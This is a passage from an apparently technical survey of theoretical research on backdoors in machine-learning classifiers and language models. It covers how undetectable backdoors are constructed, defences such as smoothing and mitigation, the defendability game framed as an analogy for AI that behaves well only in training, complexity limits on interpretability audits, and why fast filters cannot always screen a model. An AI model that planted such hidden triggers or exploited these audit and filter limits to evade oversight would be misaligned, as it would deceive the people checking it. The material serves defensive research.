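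An examiner could look for the backdoor using accuracy alone. The noisy ResNets averaged 86.8% accuracy on everyday objects, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and the backdoored ones averaged 78.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.3. Flagging every model below 85% would catch most of the backdoored ones and almost none of the noisy ones. The experiments don't show whether a backdoor weak enough for the proof to apply would still work.

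### Is a noisy network a fair comparison?

Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object to the noisy reference for a different reason. Ordinary training does not add random noise to a classifier's last layers, so the reference is not a naturally occurring distribution of models. They also note that the proof depends on ReLU units, which many newer networks do not use.

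Choudhary and colleagues anticipated the first objection and reply that the clean models need not come from any real training process. Their argument relies only on how a sound detector must classify models, and such a detector must classify a harmless noisy model as harmless wherever it came from.

Whether this reply succeeds depends on what the examiner is looking for. If the examiner only wants to find backdoors, flagging a harmless noisy model is a mistake, and the reply is good. But a repository could instead reject any model that does not look like the product of ordinary training. It would lose a few harmless models and might catch the backdoored ones. The theorem does not rule this out, because it shows only that malicious changes look like harmless noise. Nobody has shown that the noise itself would go unnoticed. In the terms of the 2022 definition, Choudhary and colleagues proved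 undetectability for the procedure "train, then add noise", much as the 2024 paper did for "train, then obfuscate".

Eggen and colleagues keep ordinary trained weights as the reference, but they do not prove undetectability. They also add variance along a direction in the weights of one late layer, but they choose a direction that the trained network already uses to separate two classes. The examiner has to decide whether a given set of weights came from the distribution that training produces or from the same distribution with the extra variance. They conjecture that, for some settings, no practical test can do this with a useful probability of success. They argue that trained weights already vary strongly along the directions the network has learned, so a planted direction would look like one more learned feature.

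This conjecture is weaker than the earlier claims in several ways. Sparse PCA is hard because the examiner doesn't know which direction has the added variance, but Eggen and colleagues grant that a strong examiner could estimate that direction and know how much variance was added. Such an examiner would lack only the amount of variance a clean network would have in that direction. Training a few clean networks on the same task would help the examiner estimate this, but the threat model assumes that the examiner lacks the data, computing power or expertise to do so. The 2022 definition allows any efficient examiner, including one who runs the honest training procedure. Eggen and colleagues also don't specify the range of added variance or layer sizes for which the conjecture should hold.

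They acknowledge that they have no proof, and say that a proof would probably need a mathematical description of the weights that training produces. Finding such a description is an open problem. They suggest that a proof would have limited practical value anyway, since existing defences fail against their backdoor. This argument in effect returns to the standard of evidence that Goldwasser and colleagues had criticised.

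The experiments used ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer on everyday objects and three sets of medical images, with 16 combinations of network and class pair. Neural Cleanse detected none of the backdoors. The triggered images fooled the backdoored networks between 85% and 100% of the time, but many also fooled the clean ones. A trigger designed to turn cars into trucks worked on 91% of car images in the clean transformer and 95% in the backdoored one, so an attacker would gain little from that backdoor. For two types of blood cell, the backdoor raised the rate from 0% to 89%.

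### Deep networks with a random first layer

Bogdanov and colleagues return to networks with a known reference distribution, but allow many layers. Their theorem applies under three constraints:

- The first layer is an m-by-n matrix of independent normally distributed numbers, with m much smaller than n, and training leaves it alone.
- The remaining layers, taken together, stretch or shrink the distance between two inputs only within fixed limits.
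- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The paper defends each constraint. Such random matrices are a standard way to shorten long inputs while roughly preserving the distances between them, and other researchers have limited how far layers can stretch distances in order to make networks more robust. The second constraint still excludes many networks. An ordinary ReLU unit outputs 0 for every negative total, so it can map different inputs to the same output. The theorem instead uses "leaky" units, which multiply negative totals by a small number such as 0.01. The later layers also cannot output fewer values than they receive, as a classifier does when it turns hundreds of values into ten scores. The result suits embedding models, which turn each input into a list of numbers so that similar inputs get similar lists.

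The backdoor also works differently from Snoogle's, whose key flips a decision with a small change to the input. Here the key is a vector z of +1s and −1s, and adding it to any input changes the input a lot but leaves the output almost unchanged. A system that matches items by comparing their outputs could then report a false match.

The guarantee is stronger than computational indistinguishability in one respect, because it holds however much computing power an examiner has. Bogdanov and colleagues bound the total variation distance between the clean and backdoored models, which is the largest difference any examiner can achieve between its probability of flagging one and its probability of flagging the other. For example, a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time are at distance 0.1. An examiner who flags a coin when a single toss lands heads will flag the biased coin 60%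 of the time and the fair coin 50% of the time, and no other test of a single toss gives a larger difference. Bogdanov and colleagues call a backdoor statistically undetectable if the distance shrinks towards zero as the network grows.

Even an examiner with unlimited time could not expose the backdoor by finding a key. An honestly drawn matrix almost certainly has vectors of the same kind, so finding one would not prove that the matrix was malicious. The malicious trainer's matrix is nearly ordinary, but the trainer knows one of its hidden vectors in advance. The malicious procedure does differ slightly from honest drawing, because it produces matrices with more such vectors slightly more often.

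### How large the distance is

The distance is at most of order √(m/n). For m = 100 and n = 10,000, which could be a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, √(m/n) is √0.01, or 0.1. Taken at face value, this means that an examiner could flag at most 55% of backdoored networks while flagging 45% of clean ones. But the bound hides a logarithmic factor. The derivation gives √((m/n)·log(n/m)), which is about 0.21 here, and there is also an unspecified constant. (One statement of the theorem prints the logarithm as log(m/n), which would be negative.)

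This bound is not negligible in the cryptographic sense, because √(m/n) shrinks too slowly. With m fixed at 100, √(m/n) falls to 0.01 only when n reaches a million.

A better proof could not fix this, because Bogdanov and colleagues also give an efficient test that achieves a gap of order √(m/n). The examiner squares all the weights in the first layer and adds them up. In the example, the total for a clean network averages 1,000,000. A backdoored matrix has almost no component along the key, so each of its 100 rows adds about one less to the total, which averages 999,900. The standard deviation is about 1,400, so the best cut-off gives a gap of only about 0.03, too small to be useful on a single network. But a customer who received 1,000 networks from the same supplier, each with its own key, could add up the totals and reach a gap of about 0.7.

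This backdoor therefore does not meet the 2022 definition, which requires a negligible gap. An examiner with unlimited computing power could detect the 2022 white-box backdoors.

### Backdoor strength

Bogdanov and colleagues also measure how much the key helps. They define backdoor strength as a ratio. The numerator is the smallest difference between outputs that an efficient attacker without the key can achieve, using any two distinct inputs. The denominator is the largest difference that the key holder ever gets when adding the key to an input. If attackers without the key can do no better than 0.5 and the key holder always gets below 0.001, the strength is at least 500. A strength above one means that the key holder can always get a smaller difference than any efficient attacker without the key.

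The 2022 definitions include no such requirement, so they count some trivial cases as backdoors. Suppose honest training produces classifiers with adversarial examples that anyone can find efficiently. A trainer could run the honest procedure unchanged, keep a copy of the classifier as the "key", and have Activate search for an adversarial example. This backdoor is perfectly undetectable because the classifier was trained honestly. It is also non-replicable in the 2022 sense, since seeing altered inputs doesn't help people who could already make them.

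The cosine network from 2022 has a similar problem. The proof of undetectability is still correct, but outsiders can beat the key holder at finding adversarial examples, so the strength of the backdoor is less than one. Bogdanov and colleagues credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

In the new construction, the strength is at least of order 2^(n/m), divided by √(nm) and by a factor for how much the later layers distort distances. With m = 100 and n = 10,000, the first term is about 10³⁰ and √(nm) is 1,000, leaving 10²⁷. Each layer of leaky units that multiply by 0.01 divides this bound by 100. Even if the weights cause no distortion, the bound is therefore about 10⁷ with ten layers and below one with 14. A backdoor might still be useful in a deeper network, but the theorem would no longer guarantee it.

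The guarantee on strength assumes that certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case, while undetectability needs no assumption. The 2022 white-box constructions instead relied on an assumption to keep the secret hidden, and they did not guarantee that the secret was useful.

Bogdanov and colleagues report only a small experiment, which they describe as a proof of concept. They trained an embedding network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale images of clothing in ten categories. In their example, the network placed an image of an ankle boot much closer to its backdoored version than to another boot chosen at random. They also suggest a benign use, in which a developer reveals the key to prove who trained a model. As with the cosine network, a single altered input next to its original reveals the key, though they think the key could be made reusable with cryptographic proofs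 that reveal nothing about it.

As with the cosine network, the bank's remedy is to supply the random first layer itself. Snoogle is then in the same position as any outsider, and under the lattice assumption it cannot efficiently find a key of this kind.

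## Can a backdoor be neutralised without being found?

The undetectability results limit what an examiner can learn about a classifier, but the bank doesn't need to know whether Snoogle planted a backdoor as long as any backdoor stops working. A co-author of the 2022 definition, Or Zamir, compares this to washing one's hands, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there were none. The bank would have to treat every classifier this way, since it can't tell which ones need it.

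In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues considered three defences against backdoors in a classifier, one used while an outside company trains it, one after delivery, and one each time the client uses it.

### Verified training with trusted random numbers

As the cosine network showed, a proof that Snoogle ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data is only useful if the bank also secures the random numbers. The bank can supply them itself, require Snoogle to prove that it drew them correctly, or have several servers generate them jointly with a coin-flipping protocol. In a simple version of this protocol, each server picks a random string and publishes a sealed form of it, and then all the servers open their strings and add them up. The total is random as long as one server is honest, because nobody can change a string after seeing the others.

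Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. More seriously, the proof only helps a customer who knows which algorithm to run but lacks the computing power to run it. A bank that hires Snoogle for its expertise has no agreed algorithm to check the work against, and Goldwasser and colleagues left that case open.

### Smoothing

The bank can also change how it uses the classifier. Instead of asking for the score of an application x, it adds random noise to x many times and averages the scores:

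h̃(x) = the average of h(x + t),

where each entry of t is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If x and y are close, their clouds of noisy copies almost coincide, so the two averages are similar. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for any h with scores between −1 and 1,

|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − y‖,

where e√2 is about 3.84. With σ = 10, a backdoor that moves the input by a distance of 0.5 can change the smoothed score by at most 0.19. The bound assumes nothing else about h, which matters because Snoogle wrote it. The average is also cheap to estimate, in the sense that the number of noisy copies doesn't depend on the size of the input, although getting within 0.01 with 98% confidence takes nearly 100,000 of them.

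Smoothing reduces accuracy because it also blurs real distinctions between inputs. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over some region, and the correct score changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then the average error grows by at most 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of entries. The bank doesn't have to rely on these assumptions, since it can measure the smoothed classifier's accuracy on its own data.

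The defence fails if the backdoor changes the input by much more than σ. The signature-based backdoor in a 224 by 224 pixel image changed up to 513 entries. If each changes by 1, the input moves by about 23, and the bound limits the change in score to 1 only if σ is at least 87. That much noise would obscure an image whose entries lie between 0 and 1. Much less noise would spoil an ordinary signature, because a single wrong bit invalidates it. But Snoogle can store the signature in an error-correcting code, which tolerates some wrong bits, and can choose a larger change once it knows σ. In the extreme case, the noise needed to disable the backdoor would make the classifier useless on honest applications. Smoothing is therefore reliable only if the bank can notice or rule out large changes some other way.

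The guarantee can also be too weak to cover even small changes. In the paper's example, the input has d binary entries, and smoothing at most triples the error while resisting a number of flipped entries proportional to √d. If the original error is 0.1, the stated bound doesn't cover even one flipped entry until d reaches about 560 million. The constants are loose, so the true protection is better than the bound suggests.

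### Training the classifier further

Customers often adjust a classifier after delivery by running more gradient descent on their own data. The bank might hope this will disrupt a backdoor with far less work than training from scratch.

Further training on the bank's data usually wouldn't disrupt the signature-based backdoor. That data contains no valid signatures, so the part of the network that checks them always returns "invalid". If that part ends in a threshold or ReLU unit, small changes to its weights leave the output unchanged, so gradient descent on the loss doesn't move them.

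Goldwasser and colleagues also prove more generally that any network of threshold units can be rewritten, in time proportional to its size, as a network that gives the same answer on every input and that gradient descent never changes, whatever loss the customer chooses. The construction places three copies of the network side by side and adds an output unit that takes a majority vote, returning 1 if the copies' outputs add up to at least 3/2.

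Changing a single weight inside one copy can at most flip that copy's answer, and the other two outvote it. Unmodified copies always agree, so their votes total 0 or 3, and the voting unit gives the same result with any threshold strictly between those values. The weight on one copy's vote can also move from 1 to anything above −1/2 without changing the result. Since no small change to any one weight affects the output, the gradient is zero and gradient descent takes no step.

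This network is deliberately contrived. Anyone reading the weights would see three identical copies, and a customer who tried to train it would notice that training changed nothing. The vote protects against changes to one copy at a time, but not against noise added to every weight. Still, the theorem shows that the bank can't rely on further gradient descent to remove a backdoor from a network somebody else designed. Goldwasser and colleagues left open how far their white-box backdoors could be made to survive such training.

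### Correcting a program that is sometimes wrong

A fourth defence adapts a technique from the 1980s called random self-reduction, which turns one question into several random ones. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, illustrate it with a program P that adds and subtracts modulo n, meaning that it keeps only the remainder after division by n. P gives a wrong answer on 15% of its inputs, scattered at random. To compute x + y reliably, pick a random number u and calculate

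P(P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u)).

For example, let n = 100, x = 37 and y = 85, so that the correct answer is 22. If u = 64, the inner calls should return 1 (from 101) and 21, and the outer call should return 22. All three calls are correct about 0.85³, or 61%, of the time. Each new u gives another attempt, and when n is large, a majority vote among 101 attempts gives the correct answer about 99% of the time. The procedure does not involve finding the errors in P, and it does no harm if there are none.

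Scattered errors are easier to correct than malicious ones. An attacker who wanted to corrupt sums involving 37 could make P(37, +, u) wrong for every u, which affects only a small share of inputs but defeats the vote. To withstand an attacker, the method must make each query, taken alone, look like a random draw from the inputs on which the classifier is known to be accurate. Snoogle can't corrupt many of those without lowering overall accuracy, which the bank can measure. Smoothing lacks this protection because it queries only the neighbourhood of one input. Snoogle could corrupt the whole neighbourhood of a favoured customer's application, and smoothing would return the corrupted answer.

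### A definition of secure mitigation

In 2024 Goldwasser and colleagues defined a backdoor broadly, as any malicious choice among the functions that are accurate enough on average. Their defender, called a mitigator, can query the suspect model and may draw some correctly labelled examples. For each data source there must be a fixed "canonical" distribution of clean models that doesn't depend on the suspect model. The mitigator is secure if, given any sufficiently accurate model, it outputs an accurate model whose distribution is almost the same as the canonical one. In the strongest version, the total variation distance between the two distributions is negligible.

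The canonical distribution must be fixed before Snoogle chooses its model. The bank therefore gets practically the same result whichever model Snoogle delivers. The definition doesn't require the output to be correct on every input.

A bank could satisfy the definition by discarding the classifier and training its own, so mitigation is only worthwhile if it takes less work than that. Local mitigation saves work by computing the clean answer for a single input, while global mitigation produces a whole clean model. Both need the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the bank can check with random examples. They also need the correct answers to have a particular structure. The bank has to assume they do, but this depends on the world, which Snoogle doesn't control.

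### Which functions can be cleaned

The global result covers functions whose inputs are strings of +1s and −1s, all equally likely. Every such function can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of entries. For example, the majority of three entries is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

A function is τ-heavy if every nonzero weight in this sum is at least τ in size, so the majority function is 0.5-heavy. The theorem requires the correct labels to be close to a τ-heavy function, and the suspect model to have an average squared error of at most (τ/6)². Each weight in the suspect model is then within τ/3 of the matching weight in the τ-heavy function. Products with a nonzero weight in the τ-heavy function therefore have a weight of at least 2τ/3 in size in the suspect model, and all others have at most τ/3.

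The Goldreich-Levin algorithm (1989) queries the model to find all the products with large weights. It returns the same list whatever Snoogle did. The mitigator then estimates the weights from correctly labelled examples instead of taking them from the suspect model. The final model therefore does not depend on any choice Snoogle could have made, except with negligible probability.

For some functions, mitigation takes much less computation than learning. If the correct answer depends on only log₂ n of the input's n entries, researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn the function from random examples, but mitigation takes polynomial time. However, the suspect model must be extremely accurate. Such functions are guaranteed to be τ-heavy only up to τ = 2/n, and for yes-or-no answers the theorem requires an error rate of at most (τ/12)². With 1,000 entries, the model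 can be wrong on at most one input in 36 million.

The local results cover numerical predictions, with inputs spread evenly over a bounded convex region (one without dents or holes). Suppose the correct answer is close to a linear function of the input's entries. To clean the prediction for an input x*, the mitigator picks two random points on a line through x*, queries the model at both, draws a straight line through the two answers, and reads off the value at x*. It repeats this many times and takes the median. The difficult part is choosing the points so that each one, considered alone, is evenly distributed over the region. Picking the second point evenly along the line doesn't work, because in high dimensions nearly all of a region's volume is near its edge.

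The number of queries doesn't depend on n, and the mitigator needs no labelled examples, while learning a linear function from scratch takes at least on the order of n of them. But errors grow by a factor proportional to n. Both random points tend to be far from x* and close to each other, so a small error at either one tilts the line and becomes a large error at x*. The theorem guarantees an answer within δ of the correct value if the suspect model is within δ/(20n) on most inputs. If a model predicts a sum of money from 100 figures, guaranteeing an answer within $1,000 requires the suspect model to be within 50 cents on most inputs.

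If the noise in the real labels is not malicious, the mitigator can use some labelled examples to reduce this growth to about n^0.9 and to prevent Snoogle from pushing the average prediction for any input up or down. For polynomials of degree d, the mitigator instead queries d + 1 points on a line and fits a curve. The errors then grow by a factor of order (nd²)^d, which is 160,000 for n = 100 and d = 2, ignoring constants.

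Goldwasser and colleagues also show that some structure is necessary. If the defender knows nothing about how the inputs are distributed, a result published by Vitaly Feldman in 2009 implies that learning by querying a model is no faster than learning from random examples, up to constant factors. The same is true if the correct labels have no pattern, since each query then reveals only one input's label. Loan decisions and images have some structure, but nobody has shown that it is the structure these theorems need. The 2024 paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models.

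### When mitigation is possible and detection is not

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compare the two kinds of defence against adversarial inputs submitted while a model is in use, rather than against planted backdoors. A defender using detection must recognise malicious inputs, while one using mitigation must answer them correctly but need not recognise them.

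Gluch and Goldwasser prove that detection and mitigation are equivalent for classification. Mitigation implies detection because a defender who can work out the correct label can flag any input where the model's answer differs. This comparison is uninformative for a model that generates text or images, since two different outputs can both be correct. They construct a generative task for which mitigation is possible but detection is provably impossible, and the mitigation needs far fewer examples than the original training. The proof relies on several strong cryptographic assumptions, including the existence of a form of encryption that allows computation on encrypted data. The task is artificial, so the result shows that mitigation can be possible without detection, but not how often this happens.

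### The defendability game

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center studied a related question in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). They were interested in backdoors as an analogy for AI systems that behave well only during training. In their game, the defender receives one input and must decide whether it triggers a backdoor. The game uses a class of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all decision trees of a certain size, and the attacker knows the defender's strategy.

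1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. The trigger x* is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. A coin flip determines whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*. The defender sees the function's full description and can draw random inputs labelled by that function, and must say which case it is.

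The attacker has to commit to f before the trigger x* is drawn. Otherwise it could choose an f that already has a backdoor and create f* by removing it. For example, suppose every function in the class returns 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew x* could choose an f that returns 1 at x* and an f* that returns 1 at some other random input. Whether the defender received f or f*, it would see a function with one random special input, together with an unrelated random input, and could only guess which case it was in.

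In *Oblivious Defense*, the attacker chooses the input and the correct labels come from nature. Christiano and colleagues instead let the attacker choose the correct function, and the trigger is drawn at random. They also let the defender read the model's code, but give it no correctly labelled examples. Because the trigger is random, their guarantees don't cover a Snoogle that targets one favoured customer. Nor do they cover one that constructs triggers by adding signatures, since a random application almost never contains a valid signature.

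### Defence without computational limits

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The VC dimension also determines, roughly, how many examples it takes to learn a function from the class. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is 1 minus a constant times VC dimension × ε, or one half if that is larger. Reliable defence is possible exactly when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, and in this sense defence is as hard as learning.

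The defender draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs, labels them with the function it was given, and uses a standard learning method to predict the label of the suspicious input. Since f and f* differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs, there is at least an 80% chance that they agree on the whole sample. The prediction is then the same as if f had labelled the sample, even if the defender was given f*. The defender repeats this many times and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the function's own answer. For a VC dimension of 10 and ε of one in 100,000, the proof bounds the failure rate at about 0.15%.

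If ε is at least 1 divided by the VC dimension, the attacker can defeat any defence. The attacker takes a set of inputs that the class can label in every way and chooses a random labelling of them as f. Flipping the trigger's label gives an equally plausible labelling, so the defender learns nothing. Classes of large neural networks can have VC dimensions in the billions, in which case the theorem guarantees a defence only against backdoors that affect fewer than about one input in a billion.

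### Defence with limited computation

The prediction method in this proof takes exponential time. If a polynomial-time algorithm can learn the class, the defender can use it instead, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable.

A class of functions can be defended against backdoors even if no efficient algorithm can learn it, at least in an idealised setting where every program can consult the same huge table of random answers. Christiano and colleagues build a class of 2ⁿ functions from separate parts of this table. No efficient algorithm can learn them, because a random function's values on some inputs don't help predict its values on others. But any two of the functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid f* to choose and the defender wins automatically. In a variant, the functions can treat one input as a special case. This gives the attacker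 a valid f*, but the defender can look for the special case in the code.

In this sense, efficient defence is strictly easier than efficient learning. However, Christiano and colleagues only conjecture that this holds for functions that ordinary programs can compute efficiently, and they know of no natural class of functions that is defendable but not learnable.

Decision trees are a more natural example of a class for which defence is faster than learning. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches an endpoint, or leaf, that gives the answer. If inputs are strings of random bits, the defender only has to count the questions asked and reject the input if there were too many. Suppose f and f* have at most 1,000 leaves each and differ on at most one input in 2⁶⁰. They differ on every input that reaches the same two leaves as x*, and there would be too many of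 these inputs unless the two paths had at least 60 questions in total. At least one path must therefore have 30 or more. A random input reaches a leaf that deep in f with probability at most 1,000/2³⁰, or about one in a million, so the long path is almost always in f*. The defender runs the tree once and needs no examples. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because it uses the way the function computes its answer.

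### Why obfuscation defeats the defender

The class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attack that shows this also uses a puncturable pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key K. The key's owner can produce a "punctured" key, which computes the function correctly everywhere except at one chosen input and reveals nothing useful about the output there.

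The attacker's original function f is an obfuscated program that computes the pseudorandom function using K. After seeing the trigger x*, the attacker punctures the key at x*. The backdoored function f* is an obfuscated program that has the wrong answer for x* hard-coded and uses the punctured key on every other input. It differs from f on one input out of 2ⁿ.

The proof that no efficient defender can tell f from f* uses a third program that never appears in the game. It is f* with the correct answer written in for x*. This program computes the same function as f, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from f* in only one written-in bit, and telling them apart would require predicting the pseudorandom function's output at x* from the punctured key alone. An efficient defender therefore does at most negligibly better than guessing. A defender who also had the full key K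 could compute the correct answer for x* and compare, so the attack works only if the defender sees just the finished circuit.

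## How hard is it, in principle, to interpret or audit a neural network?

An attacker can defeat an auditor by obfuscating code, or deliberately scrambling it, but networks that nobody has scrambled are also hard to understand. Since 2020, several groups have used complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, to work out how much of that difficulty is unavoidable. They turn an auditor's question into a precise computational problem, then prove that an efficient method for answering it on every network would also solve problems that researchers believe are intractable.

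### NP and the class above it

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has evidence that an efficient algorithm can check. An example is vertex cover, the problem of deciding whether k guards, each standing in one room of a building, can watch every corridor between rooms from one of its ends. Good positions may be hard to find, but anyone can quickly check a proposed set.

A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for every problem in NP. It is NP-complete if it is also in NP, as vertex cover is. Nobody has proved that NP-hard problems lack efficient algorithms, but most researchers believe it. The results below assume this or something similar.

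Some problems are harder because even a proposed solution is hard to check. The task is to decide whether there is a choice A such that some condition holds for every B. Even when A is given, there may be too many Bs to try. These problems form the class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP. Formally, it contains the problems that would be in NP if the checking algorithm could get the answer to any NP question in a single step.

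### Explaining a single decision

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, wanted to test the common claim that decision trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks. They proposed comparing models by how much computation it takes to explain their decisions. Their inputs consist of yes-or-no entries, like a loan form made of tick boxes, and they studied these questions about a classifier and an application x:

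- Minimum change: is there an application that differs from x in at most k entries and gets the opposite decision?
- Minimum sufficient reason: is there a set of at most k entries of x that guarantees the decision, whatever the other entries are?
- Counting completions: if some entries of x are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval?

| Question | Decision trees | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
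|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting completions | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

#P is the counting version of NP, and researchers believe it is harder than Σ₂ᵖ. Neural networks are at least as hard to interpret as the other models on every question, while trees are easier than linear classifiers on one question and harder on another.

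The minimum-change result uses a reduction from vertex cover, which can work as follows. Build a network with one input per room, set to 1 if a guard stands there and 0 if not, and one hidden unit per corridor. The unit for the corridor between rooms a and b outputs 1 − xₐ − x_b if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so it outputs 1 only when neither end has a guard. The network outputs "yes" if the hidden units add up to 0. With no guards it outputs "no", and changing at most k inputs can flip this to "yes" exactly when k guards are enough to cover every corridor. An efficient method for finding minimum changes in every network would therefore also solve vertex cover efficiently.

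For linear classifiers, an efficient algorithm can count completions to within any chosen percentage of the true number, but under standard assumptions no such algorithm exists for neural networks. The bank could still try 10,000 random completions and estimate the share of approvals to within about one percentage point. But an estimate within 10% of the true count must distinguish no approvals from one, and random sampling can't do that. It would almost certainly miss a backdoor that responds to a few applications among billions.

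### Considering only realistic inputs

A sufficient reason has to hold for every way of filling in the other entries, including combinations that no real applicant would submit. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) studies a version that ignores those combinations. It adds a detector π, a second model that accepts realistic inputs and rejects the rest. A set of entries is then a sufficient reason if the classifier gives the same answer on every completed input that π accepts.

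They proved that the computation needed to explain the classifier is then dominated by the computation needed to explain the detector. Their example is a decision tree that sorts small images into "0" and "1". An efficient algorithm can find a set of pixels that guarantees the tree's answer but would no longer do so if any one pixel were dropped. With a neural network as the detector, the same task is NP-hard.

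To see why in a simplified case, suppose the tree answers "1" if one particular pixel is white and "0" if it is black, and that pixel is black in the image under study. A set of other pixels from that image guarantees the answer "0" unless the detector accepts an image that has the same values at those pixels but a white deciding pixel. Checking for such an image means searching the detector's inputs, which is NP-hard when the detector is an arbitrary network.

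The theorem applies to whichever detector the auditor uses, so the difficulty remains even though practical detectors only approximate the real distribution of inputs. A very simple detector would limit the difficulty, but telling images of digits from all other images is usually harder than telling a 0 from a 1, so it tends to need a more complicated model.

### Finding circuits

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network through its internal parts instead of its inputs. Much of this work looks for circuits, small subnetworks responsible for a particular behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) defines many versions of the search for a circuit and classifies their difficulty. Given a network M, an input x and a number u, the basic version is to find a circuit C of at most u units such that C(x)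 = M(x) when C runs without the rest of the network.

This local problem, which concerns a single input, is NP-complete. The global problem, which requires C(x) = M(x) for every possible x, is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Any NP-complete problem can be translated efficiently into a question about whether a logical formula can be true, and engineers have built good solvers for such questions. The global problem has no such efficient translation unless NP = Σ₂ᵖ. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the network on a test set but not elsewhere.

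Other definitions of a circuit do not make the search much easier. An auditor might look for a few units whose removal changes the network's output, or for units that make the network produce a certain output when set to their values from another input. The local version of each problem is NP-complete, and the global version is NP-hard.

Some NP-hard problems become manageable when one quantity is small. Vertex cover, the problem of placing k guards at junctions so that they watch every road on a map, takes about 2ᵏ steps multiplied by the size of the map, so with 20 guards even a huge map is feasible. Adolfi and colleagues proved that, under a standard conjecture, no algorithm of this kind finds small circuits, even if the network has few layers, its weights are small and the circuit itself is small.

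Accepting an approximate answer doesn't remove the difficulty either. No efficient algorithm, even one that makes random choices, can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest one, or within whatever percentage the auditor chooses. The percentage result doesn't by itself rule out a cruder guarantee, such as a circuit at most ten times the smallest size.

### What a brute-force search involves

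The obvious way to find the smallest circuit is to try every subset of units, but a network with n units has 2ⁿ subsets. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked with small image classifiers. Their network for handwritten digits has 31 units to choose from, according to the paper (the layer sizes it lists add up to 34), which gives 2³¹, or about 2.1 billion, subsets. At a million subsets per second, checking each on one input would take about 36 minutes. Their network for everyday objects has 72 components, each a filter that scans the image for some pattern. Checking its 2⁷², or about 4.7 × 10²¹, subsets at the same speed would take about 150 million years.

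Limiting the circuit's size helps only if the limit is small, because the 72 filters have 62,268 subsets of at most three filters but about 635 billion of at most ten.

In practice, researchers use shortcuts. A common one is to remove one component at a time and leave it out if the network's behaviour hardly changes. Adolfi and colleagues argue that these methods can give interesting results because they solve the easier problem of finding a quasi-minimal circuit. This kind of circuit reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one known unit whose removal breaks it.

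For a single input, a binary search finds a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour but stops working if one particular unit is removed. The whole network reproduces the behaviour, and we can assume that an empty one does not. The search puts the units in some order, removes the first half and tests what is left. If the remaining circuit still works, the search removes more units, and otherwise it puts some back, halving the uncertain range each time. This takes 5 tests for 31 units and 20 for a million.

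However, a quasi-minimal circuit can contain any amount of irrelevant material. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has six components and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of the components equal 1. The first component equals x₂, the second and third both equal x₁, the fourth and fifth both equal 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ, and the sixth is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs x₂.

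All six components together count as quasi-minimal, since removing the first changes the output. The first three components form a better circuit, in which removing any one breaks the behaviour, though removing the second and third together does not. The second and fourth components together also compute x₂, and neither can be dropped. The smallest circuit is the first component alone. An auditor could therefore receive quite different but accurate explanations of the same network.

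### Filtering instead of interpreting

An auditor could filter a network's inputs and outputs instead of trying to understand the network itself. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied whether such filters can always protect users of a language model. In their setting, the filter's designers can query the untrusted model while they train the filter, but they can't read the model's weights. The filter must accept harmless prompts, drawn from a source that produces many different ones, and reject prompts that lead to harmful outputs.

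The filter must also run much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues argue that a filter as capable as the model could replace it, and someone would then have to make sure the filter was safe.

Their main result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. The best-known candidate requires squaring a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can use a shortcut, but everyone else must do the squarings one after another.

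Under this assumption, for every source of harmless prompts there exist a language model and a second source of prompts that make it produce harmful outputs, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. Roughly, telling them apart requires a computation that the model has time to run and the filter doesn't. Two variants hold against every polynomial-time filter and need weaker assumptions, but they require a model that holds a key that helps malicious users.

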